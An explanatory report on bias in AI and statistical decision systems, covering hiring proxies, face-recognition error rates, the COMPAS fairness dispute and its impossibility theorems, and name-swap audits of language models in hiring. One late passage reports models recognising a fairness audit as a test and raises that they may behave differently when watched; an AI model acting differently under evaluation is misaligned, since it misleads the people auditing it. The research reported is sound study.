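|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 20 | 40 | 6 | 46% |
| No | 20 | 80 | 10 | 24 | 34% |

The model learns that football players are more likely to be hired and gives them higher scores. If 200 similar people apply and the company interviews the top 100, it interviews 80 men and 20 women. Women received 37.5 per cent of the jobs under the biased managers but now receive only 20 per cent of the interviews. The disparity has grown because the cutoff gives every football player an interview and everyone else none, even though their scores differ only modestly.

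The company could delete football as well, but real CVs contain many other clues to an applicant's sex. If three independent clues are each right 80 per cent of the time, following the majority gives the right answer about 90 per cent of the time. Amazon's models could draw on some 50,000 terms.

Better labels would solve the problem in this example. If the company trained the model on how well people did the job, and men and women did it equally well, football would not help predict performance and the model would give it no weight. Deciding whether to remove a proxy is harder when it also carries relevant information. A hospital that deleted every input related to race might lose facts about patients' illnesses, and an employer might lose evidence of skill. Whether using such an input is justified depends partly on the legal tests for disparate impact.

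Some checks would miss the football problem. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated test that changes only a sign of group membership in an otherwise identical CV. Changing a footballer's name from John to Joan would not alter the score here, so the model would pass. To find the disparity, the company would have to compare the results of real men and women, so it would need to record applicants' sex even if the model never receives it.

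### Too little data on some groups

A model usually performs worse on kinds of people who were rare in its training data. *Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. It used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by skin type and sex. The products misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

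A single average would have hidden much of this difference, and so would the test collections developers were using. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80 per cent of one well-known collection and 86 per cent of another. A product could therefore do well on a standard test even if it often failed darker-skinned women. Tantalaki and colleagues call this evaluation bias.

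Microsoft, one of the three providers, soon greatly improved its results for Black women by balancing its data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026). In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that predicted a person's sex.

*Gender Shades* did not test face recognition, which judges whether two pictures show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does so regularly. For its 2019 study of demographic differences, NIST used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Its tests now show small differences between groups in how often software misses a correct match, but large ones in how often it matches two different people. The Federation of American Scientists gives these averages for the ten best-performing products in March 2025:

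- People from West Africa had about 23 times as many false matches as people from Eastern Europe.
- Women had about 4.6 times as many as men.
- People over 65 had about 2.9 times as many as people aged 20 to 35.

These ratios may overstate the differences in practice. NIST uses country of origin as a stand-in for race, and mislabelled photographs, which may be more common in some countries' records, can look like false matches. The chief scientist of a leading face-recognition company says the company finds a difference of only about 1.5 times between racial groups. However, that figure is the company's account of its own product, while NIST applies the same tests to every company's product.

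Collecting more pictures of underrepresented people can help, as Microsoft's experience suggests, but equal numbers do not guarantee equal results. The BUPT-Balancedface dataset includes as many Asian and Indian faces as Caucasian and African ones, but researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the frame. In some experiments, models trained on balanced data still performed unequally, and less balanced data sometimes gave fairer results. The Federation of American Scientists finds that some companies sharply reduced the relative differences between groups within two or three years, while other companies' differences stayed the same or grew. Unequal performance therefore depends partly on how much effort a provider makes. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that demographic differences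 are also shrinking in the newest age-estimation software.

### One cutoff for everyone

Face-recognition software gives each pair of pictures a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a cutoff. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches vary between groups when one group's scores are shifted relative to another's. If pictures of two different people typically score higher in one group than in another, the same cutoff will produce more false matches in that group.

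*Face Recognition*, a presentation by NIST's Grother (2026), shows the size of the difference for one product. At a single worldwide cutoff, the software wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men aged 20 to 35 who were both born in Poland, and about 1 in 1,550 pairs of men of the same age who were both born in Ghana.

Either error rate may seem tolerable when a phone compares one face with its owner's, but the difference matters far more when a shop compares every customer with a watchlist. Suppose the list has 1,000 photographs, all of men from the customer's own country and age group, and that errors in each comparison are independent. A Polish man who is not on the list would then have about a 4 per cent chance of a false match on each visit, and a Ghanaian man who is not on the list about a 48 per cent chance. A mixed watchlist would produce fewer false matches, and some search software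 does not compare a face with each photograph in turn. Even so, the same cutoff can have very different consequences in different products.

A stricter cutoff reduces false matches for everyone but misses more true ones. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's Rekognition software at its default cutoff of 80 per cent, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with photographs of people under arrest. A disproportionate number of those members were people of colour. Amazon replied that it recommended 99 per cent for police work and that the ACLU's collection of photographs might have skewed the results. The ACLU objected that a product with such a default and so little guidance was dangerous, a criticism of the product's settings as much as its model.

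Raising the cutoff for everyone may still leave one group with many times more false matches than another. Separate cutoffs could equalise the rates, but they would require knowing or guessing each person's group and openly treating people differently because of it. US law forbids separate cutoffs for employment tests. A provider can avoid the dilemma if it can find a way to train a model that distinguishes people equally well in every group.

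### A setting unlike the training data

A product can perform well in its developer's tests but badly where people use it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that one leading face-recognition system misses about 1 in 500 correct matches between police photographs, but about 1 in 30 when it compares kiosk pictures with visa photographs. Poor conditions can also affect some groups more than others. NIST gives the examples of lighting too dim for dark skin and cameras that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people, both of which make software more likely to miss a correct match.

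The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. It installed the system mainly in areas with large non-white populations, and its watchlist included many low-quality pictures. After false matches, staff followed, confronted and searched customers, including an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, found that false alerts were more common in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities. It also found that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before or after installing it. The commission banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

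Even a perfectly balanced training set would not have made Rite Aid's blurred pictures reliable or changed its choice of stores. The company needed to test the system in its own stores, reject poor images and train its staff. Having a person check each match is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people often miss the software's mistakes, which tend to involve difficult pictures. People also recognise faces of their own race more accurately than those of other races.

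### Patterns inherited from a general-purpose model

A company that makes a generative product often chooses neither the training data nor the target, because it builds on a model another company has trained. Some councils in England use such products to help social workers write up and summarise cases. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested models for this purpose in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). He took the care records of 617 people, made a second version of each with the person's sex changed, and had the models summarise both versions.

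Rickman found that summaries by an early version of Google's Gemma model emphasised men's health problems more than women's and used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men. One summary described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility. When the same person was presented as a woman, the summary described her as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A social worker who relied on Gemma's summaries might offer women less help, although Rickman measured the wording and not the care anyone received.

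The experiment shows that sex changed the summaries, but it doesn't show how Gemma acquired the pattern. A plausible source is the vast amount of human writing used to train such models. A council cannot rebalance that writing, and removing sex from a record would mean changing every name and pronoun and perhaps omitting relevant medical facts. But it can run the same test on its own records before buying a product, and choose one whose model passes. Changing only the person's sex works well as a test here, unlike in the football example, because the model responds directly to signs of sex.

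### Feedback from the product's own decisions

Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a year, and police record offences in proportion to the patrols they send. For historical reasons, 60 per cent of patrols go to the first district and 40 per cent to the second, so police record 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. If software allocates next year's patrols in proportion to these records, it will send 60 per cent to the first district again. The new records will seem to justify this split, even though both districts have the same amount of crime. If the software instead moves 10 per cent of all patrols each year to the district with more recorded crime, the second district will have none after four years.

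In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When they assumed that extra patrols would uncover extra offences, the predictions concentrated further on the areas the algorithm already targeted. Police also learn about crime from victims, which weakens this effect, but few people report drug offences.

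Lending and hiring products can have a similar problem because a bank learns only whether the people it lends to repay, and an employer learns only how the people it hires perform. If a model wrongly rejects most applicants from some group, the next version will have few examples that could correct the mistake. Retraining on newer records from the same product doesn't help. The organisation needs information that doesn't depend on the product's earlier decisions, such as crime surveys for policing, or the results of approving a small random sample of applicants below the cutoff. A bank that approves such a sample will probably lose money on some of the loans, and an employer may hire some unsuitable people.

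## Measures of fairness and why they conflict

A team can test whether a product treats groups unequally by comparing how often it selects people from each group, how often it makes mistakes about them, or how reliable its predictions about them are. These comparisons can give opposite results for the same product. In 2016, during a dispute about software that American courts use, several groups of researchers proved that usually no product can pass all three.

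### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, software made by Northpointe (now Equivant), estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Defendants answer a questionnaire after their arrest, and the software gives each a score from 1 to 10. In Broward County, Florida, officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated every score above 4 as a flag for higher risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results:

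| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica focused on COMPAS's errors. Among people who were not arrested again, the software had flagged 45 per cent of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 per cent of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among people who were arrested again, it had failed to flag 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

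Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected this conclusion, arguing that the statistics ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending. The company looked instead at the people COMPAS had flagged. Among them, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants were arrested again, so a flag predicted rearrest about equally well for both groups.

Both sides' calculations were correct. ProPublica divided the 805 wrongly flagged Black defendants by all Black defendants with no new arrest, whereas Northpointe's measure compares them with all the Black defendants COMPAS flagged.

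*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified an error in the data. ProPublica's records ended in April 2016, so it should have left out everyone scored after 1 April 2014. It left out only those with no new arrest and kept 998 people who had one. Removing them lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent and shows that COMPAS's flags were less reliable than they had seemed. It does not change the 45 and 23 per cent, because ProPublica calculated those figures from people with no new arrest.

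### What each measure compares

In the definitions below, G is a person's group, a or b. Y is 1 if the predicted event happens, such as a new arrest, and 0 if it does not. D is 1 if the product flags or selects the person and 0 if it does not. P(D = 1 | G = a) is the probability that the product flags or selects a person, given that the person belongs to group a.

Equal selection rates, also known as statistical or demographic parity, require the product to select the same share of each group:

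P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

Demographic parity requires a product to select the same share of each group. COMPAS fails this measure because it flagged 59 per cent of Black defendants and 35 per cent of white defendants. The four-fifths rule is a looser version. The moral case for the measure is that groups have an equal claim to jobs, loans and other goods, and that large differences in who gets them probably reflect unequal chances earlier in life. But the measure ignores whether the product selects the right people, so an employer could satisfy it by choosing men carefully and an equal share of women at random.

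Equal error rates require two equalities. The false positive rate is the share of people the product flags among those to whom the event does not happen. The false negative rate is the share it fails to flag among those to whom it does:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = b)

The moral idea is that no group should bear more than its share of the harm from mistakes. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who helped develop this measure, told ProPublica that otherwise one group is "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* considers error rates the hardest group measure to derive from a moral principle, though it accepts that they capture a widespread intuition. It also argues that the two kinds of error differ in importance. Jailing someone who would not have reoffended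 wrongs that person, while the danger from releasing people who do reoffend depends on the total number of such mistakes, not on how they divide between groups.

Equal predictive value requires a flag to be equally reliable for each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b)

Calibration extends this to every score S. Among people with a score of s, the event must happen equally often in each group:

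P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b)

A calibrated score means the same thing for everyone, so a judge has no reason to interpret a risk score of 7 differently for Black and white defendants. This fits the idea that only facts relevant to the decision should count. However, calibration is a modest requirement. A model that gives everyone the average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless, and models trained on plenty of detailed data are often calibrated without any deliberate effort.

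Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. If f(x) is the probability that the product selects person x, and d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, it requires that for every pair:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

This expresses the old principle of treating like cases alike. What the definition requires depends almost entirely on d. A university might treat all applicants with the same test score as alike, or it might count 1,200 points from a pupil in difficult circumstances as equal to 1,400 from a more fortunate one. The definition uses probabilities because any fixed cutoff separates some people who are almost identical.

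Counterfactual fairness asks what would have happened to the same person in another group. If D(a) is the decision the person would have received as a member of group a, it requires for each person:

D(a) = D(b)

The moral idea is that nobody should lose out because of their group, even indirectly. This is a stricter test than changing only the name on a CV. In the earlier football example, the model gives John and Joan the same score if both mention football. But if John had grown up as a girl, he would probably not have played, and the model would have scored him lower. Nobody can observe that other life, so a team has to make assumptions about how sex influences interests, education and everything else on a CV, which others may dispute.

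### The arithmetic of the conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that four quantities constrain one another within any group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group to whom the event happens.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people to whom it happens.
- FNR is the false negative rate.
- FPR is the false positive rate.

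In a group of N people, the event happens to Np, and the product correctly flags Np × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the N(1 − p) people to whom the event does not happen gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p differs, FPR must differ too. Suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend. In both groups the product's flags are right 80 per cent of the time (PPV = 0.8) and it misses 20 per cent of reoffenders (FNR = 0.2):

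group A: FPR = 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20

group B: FPR = 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05

Counting people gives the same result.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the product flags | 40 | 16 |
| Others the product flags | 10 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

People in group A who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B, even though the flags are equally reliable for both groups and the product never uses group membership. In ProPublica's data, the reoffending rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Because these rates differed and COMPAS's flags were about equally reliable for both groups, its error rates could not also have been equal.

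Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores without a cutoff. They consider three conditions. Within each group, a score must equal the actual frequency of the event, so that 30 per cent of people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who don't.

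A little algebra shows why these conflict. Let h be the average score of reoffenders and l the average score of the others. If the scores match actual frequencies, the average score in a group equals its base rate:

p = p × h + (1 − p) × l

Unless h is 1, this rearranges to:

p/(1 − p) = l/(1 − h)

If h and l are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless h is 1 and l is 0, which means the product predicts everyone's future perfectly. All three conditions can therefore hold together only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a product can nearly satisfy all three only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The proofs apply to scores from any source, so a court would still face the conflict if it replaced COMPAS with a judge's own estimates.

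### Choosing a measure

The theorems show that some attractive definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, not that fairness is impossible. A product team therefore has to choose one definition and justify it for the decision at hand.

It helps to work out first how large the conflict is. If the base rates in the example were 22 and 20 per cent instead of 50 and 20, the false positive rates would be 5.6 and 5 per cent, and few people would sacrifice much elsewhere to remove that difference. With the original base rates, the team faces harder choices. It could keep flags right 80 per cent of the time and lower group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent, but the product would miss 40 of the group's 50 reoffenders. Or it could set the false positive and false negative rates at 20 per cent in both groups. A flag would then be right 80 per cent of the time in group A and only 50 per cent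 of the time in group B.

Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to let predictive values differ between groups, and tried this with the Broward data. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that reinterpreting the scores made COMPAS wrong equally often about both groups. The predictive value stayed at 59 per cent for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 per cent for Black defendants. Broward County said it had not changed how it used the scores.

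Which measure of fairness should take priority depends largely on what happens to the people a product flags. If they can lose their freedom, there is a strong case for putting equal false positive rates first. Suppose a court added 12 months to the sentence of everyone COMPAS flagged. At the error rates ProPublica reported, among defendants who would not be arrested again, this would add about two and a half more months, on average, to Black defendants' sentences than to white defendants' sentences.

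If a flag brings help, as in the hospital programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, missing someone who needs help is worse than flagging someone who doesn't. The case also shows why a team must say which outcome a measure refers to. The hospital's scores were well calibrated for the cost of care but badly calibrated for illness.

The case for equal error rates is simpler in face recognition. Two photographs either show the same person or they do not, and no difference in merit or risk between groups could justify more mistakes about one group. The software can also come close to perfect prediction, which reduces the conflict between fairness measures.

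The remedy depends on why error rates differ. Better data may close the gap if the model is worse at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk members of one group, but it may not help if the gap comes from different base rates. The textbook chapter gives the example of borrowers who default mainly because they lose their jobs, with one group in less secure work. If nobody can predict the layoffs, no amount of data will equalise the error rates. The lender could set a more lenient cutoff for that group, but it would then treat people with the same score differently.

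Another option, as in the earlier hiring example, is to choose the model with the least unequal results from several equally accurate ones. This can work because models with similar overall accuracy often make mistakes about different people, as Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues explain in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026).

One model may reject an applicant whom another, equally accurate model would accept, and group measures of fairness would not reveal this. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. They propose that providers train several comparable models and tell deployers when the models give different results for someone, so that a human can take a closer look at the case.

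### When the base rates are themselves in doubt

Critics object that this reasoning takes the base rates for granted. The rates may be wrong, because the COMPAS data record arrests and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, in which police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the records will exaggerate that group's share of reoffending. In the worked example, half of each group might really reoffend, with police catching every reoffender in group A but only two in five in group B. The recorded base rates would still be 50 and 20 per cent. Thirty of the 80 people in group B recorded as not reoffending would in fact have reoffended, and every error rate for the group would be wrong.

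An accurate base rate can also reflect injustice. If discrimination has pushed one group into insecure work, its members may really default more often, and a lender who charges them more or turns them away adds to their disadvantage. The textbook chapter describes a middle view of equal opportunity, in which people who make important decisions should partly discount differences caused by past injustice.

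Neither point affects the algebra, which holds for whatever outcome a team records. Better records might shrink the conflict, but it would disappear only if the true base rates turned out to be equal or prediction became perfect. Where a difference in base rates is real but unjust, the formula does not determine who should bear the burden. Ignoring the difference can also hurt the people this is meant to help, since a borrower who cannot repay a loan may end up worse off than without one.

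Error rates and predictive values both rely on recorded outcomes, so they inherit any bias in the records. Equal selection rates do not use outcomes, which is a reason to prefer them when a team distrusts its data. The textbook chapter suggests that it may be better to abandon prediction for a decision if base rates differ so much that nothing else can reduce a large gap in errors.

### Text and images

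The group measures need a decision about a person, and most also need an outcome to check it against. A language model that scores CVs makes such decisions, but a chatbot that writes a story about a nurse does not. No later event will show whether the story was right, so the chatbot has no false positive rate. A team could count how often the nurse is a woman, but it would have to decide whether the proper share is half, the share among real nurses or something else. Even if the stories matched that share, they could still contain demeaning portrayals. The team could have people or software label demeaning passages and compare their frequency between groups, but the result would depend on what counts as demeaning, which varies between cultures and uses.

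Researchers have published many datasets, benchmarks and other tools for measuring such representational harms. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people, most of them at technology companies, whose work included evaluating products based on language models. All 12 had run into problems that kept them from using the public tools, and no more than two of them used any one tool. Few of the people invited agreed to take part, so the interviews show what kinds of problems arise but not how common they are.

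Many participants doubted that the instruments measured what they were supposed to. One examined a dataset for detecting gender bias in hate-speech filters and found that many of its examples merely contained words about gender. Others found wrong labels. Half were uneasy about public benchmarks because a model may have seen the test during training, in which case a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave with real users.

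All the participants had also rejected instruments that did not fit their product. For example, a list of racial stereotypes may overlap little with those that appear in a particular workplace assistant. Many participants built their own tests from private data, which makes the tests more relevant, but outsiders may not be able to examine them or compare the results with those of other products.

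Even a test that works can be hard to interpret. One participant described getting a number and then having to decide when it becomes problematic. With selection rates, a team can at least start by comparing them against equal rates, but there is no obvious acceptable number of demeaning stories per thousand. Some participants gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to reduce, so companies may know least about the harms that are hardest to fix.

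## Whether language models discriminate between job applicants

Researchers test language models for discrimination in hiring much as they have long tested human employers, by submitting applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. In a 2026 test of 14 models, the only model from 2023 favoured applicants with distinctively white names. The later models either showed no clear racial gap or favoured applicants with distinctively Black names, with one exception by less than two percentage points. Other experiments give different results. A test that changes only names also cannot show whether a model picks people who can do the job.

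### The correspondence audit and its human baseline

In a correspondence audit, researchers submit matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name. Because they assign the names at random, they can attribute any difference in the replies, beyond what chance would produce, to the names.

In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent each employer four fictitious CVs, two stronger and two weaker, with a distinctively white name on one of each pair and a distinctively Black name on the other. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of applicants with white names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of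 experience did. A stronger CV raised the rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black names, an increase that may be due to chance.

The method has limits that later tests share. It measures callbacks rather than job offers, and some employers may not notice a name or connect it with race. Names can also suggest social class, although Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the typical education of mothers who chose it.

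*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports a much larger experiment, with 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Employers contacted 25.1 per cent of white-named applicants and 23.0 per cent of Black-named ones. This gap of 2.1 percentage points varied widely between companies, and a fifth of them accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women heard back equally often on average, but only because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

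### A reversal between older and newer models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this design to 14 language models from eight developers. They took 6,006 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, which gave 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in their first and last names. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one applicant at a time, and asked whether to advance that person to a phone interview. The model could answer only "yes" or "no". They then calculated:

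racial gap = (share of white-named applicants advanced − share of Black-named applicants advanced) × 100

Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer cancel out. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo advanced only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, so its gap was:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 × 100 = 2.12 percentage points

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results could be due to chance, given the number of models tested.

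The researchers compared men and women in the same way, using 48,048 pairs and 13 of the models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap. The table gives results for six models, and its third and last columns come from the test on race.

| Model | Released | Applicants advanced | Race favoured | Sex favoured | Pairs in which only one applicant advanced |
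|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | May 2023 | 91% | White, by 2.12 points | Men, by 1.92 points | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 25% | No clear gap | Women, by 5.80 points | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | July 2024 | 48% | Black, by 0.61 points | Women, by 1.85 points | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | July 2024 | 42% | Black, by 3.01 points | Women, by 0.84 points | 15.2% |
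| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 78% | No clear gap | No clear gap | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | April 2026 | 65% | Black, by 1.60 points | Women, by 0.67 points | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap, in percentage points, is almost exactly the one Kline and colleagues found among human employers. The gap is proportionally smaller because the model advanced nearly everyone. A white name raised an applicant's chances by about 2 per cent with the model and about 9 per cent with the employers. All 14 models would pass the four-fifths rule on race, but Claude 3 Haiku would narrowly fail it on sex because it advanced about 22 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women.

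The last column shows differences in individual decisions that can cancel out in the averages. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no racial gap, yet in 7.4 per cent of pairs it advanced only one of the two applicants, rejecting the white-named and the Black-named applicant about equally often. Some of this may be random variation between answers. But if the model rejects someone because of their name, making the opposite mistake about someone else does not undo the harm.

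The reversal should be treated with caution because only one of the 14 models predates 2024, and earlier evidence on pre-2024 models conflicts. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two CV-screening studies of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias. The other found neither, but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

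The test was also artificial. The researchers gave the models the employer, job title, location and date of each advertisement but no description of the work, and switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some newer models do before answering. One model, GPT-oss-120b, advanced 13 per cent of applicants in the test on race and 45 per cent in the test on sex, a difference Gao and colleagues do not explain.

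They also did not test what caused the reversal. They suggest that developers' later training, which teaches a model how to behave after it has learned from large amounts of text, first overcorrected the bias in that text and then became more balanced. Running the same audit on a single model before and after this training could check this explanation.

### Why other experiments give different results

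Results can depend on what researchers ask a model to do. GPT-4o-mini advanced women slightly more often than men in the yes-or-no test. But when Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked the same model to act as a recruiter and estimate salaries, its estimates were on average $899 higher for men. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups, and gave them to five models. Each model played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. Men received higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. Racial differences were less consistent. A model could prefer women for interviews and still reproduce the pay gap when estimating what applicants are likely to earn.

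Studies in which models score applicants mostly match the yes-or-no test's results on sex. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), An, Huang and colleagues had one of OpenAI's GPT models score applicants for entry-level jobs. It gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones, enough to change the chance of being hired by one or two percentage points at a given cutoff. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues found that five models scored Japanese CVs an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale when they had a woman's name. Differences this small affect only applicants close to the cutoff. The paper also cites a test of 22 models across 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred women.

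An earlier experiment found the opposite. In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can rank CVs by how closely they match a job description. According to Keita and colleagues, these models favoured women's names in only 11.1 per cent of cases. Embedding models work differently from chatbots, so the contrast with later studies may be due to the method as much as the date.

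Whether a model is asked to rate, decide or rank may by itself matter less than these comparisons suggest. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave the same applications to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision and a ranking. They covered lending and medical triage as well as hiring. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a gap between groups that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Black-named applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, which could be due to chance. The study had only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision, but it could detect fairly small effects. In hiring, it ruled out a racial penalty as large as one an earlier study found when models ranked requests for charity.

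Results also depend on how a CV signals gender. Keita and colleagues changed titles, pronouns and wording as well as names, describing men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". For 300 of the CVs, they tested the effect of wording separately from that of name, title and pronouns. When the wording was identical, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of the four playing a senior expert. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all four models in both roles. A large part of the pay gap therefore came from how the CVs described people, and a test that changed only names would have missed it.

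*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares four signals of a chatbot user's identity: a name, a dialect, earlier conversations and an explicit label such as "Black male". Across 14.8 million prompts, different signals of the same group changed the answers in ways that only partly overlapped. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) notes that the size and direction of the measured bias can therefore depend on the signal used.

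Telling models to be fair has worked poorly. Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models, in Japanese, to disregard the applicant's name and sex. The gap in favour of women fell only from 0.162 to 0.137 points, a change that could be due to chance. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants. That gap is four times the largest racial gap in the yes-or-no test, so short prompts may reveal little about how a model behaves in a real hiring system.

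A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application under names associated with different races, the models always ranked them equally. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. They also gave equal ranks to copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect the identical qualifications. The researchers then hid the racial comparison among applications of varying quality. The models mentioned a test of bias only 2 per cent of the time, and the researchers still found no racial gap.

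The models favoured female applicants in Japan too, even though women hold only about 11 per cent of managerial posts there. They did so even when scoring how well applicants would fit into a Japanese workplace. However, the researchers had used an AI model to convert American CVs into the Japanese format, so the careers in them were still American.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on Indian job descriptions, comparing surnames associated with officially recognised disadvantaged castes and tribes with other surnames. They found no significant average difference between the two groups, and little or no bias in a parallel test of American surnames. Individual scores could still differ sharply. For one technology job, GPT-oss-120b scored the same CV 55 out of 100 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". Other pairs differed in the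 opposite direction.

### What a name test leaves out

An audit of names needs to be paired with a test of validity, which measures whether higher scores go to people who would do the job better. A program that chose applicants at random would show no racial gap in a large enough audit, but it would be useless to an employer. In the yes-or-no test, all the models were given the same applications, yet the share they advanced ranged from 13 to 91 per cent. An applicant's prospects depended far more on which model an employer used than on the race suggested by a name.

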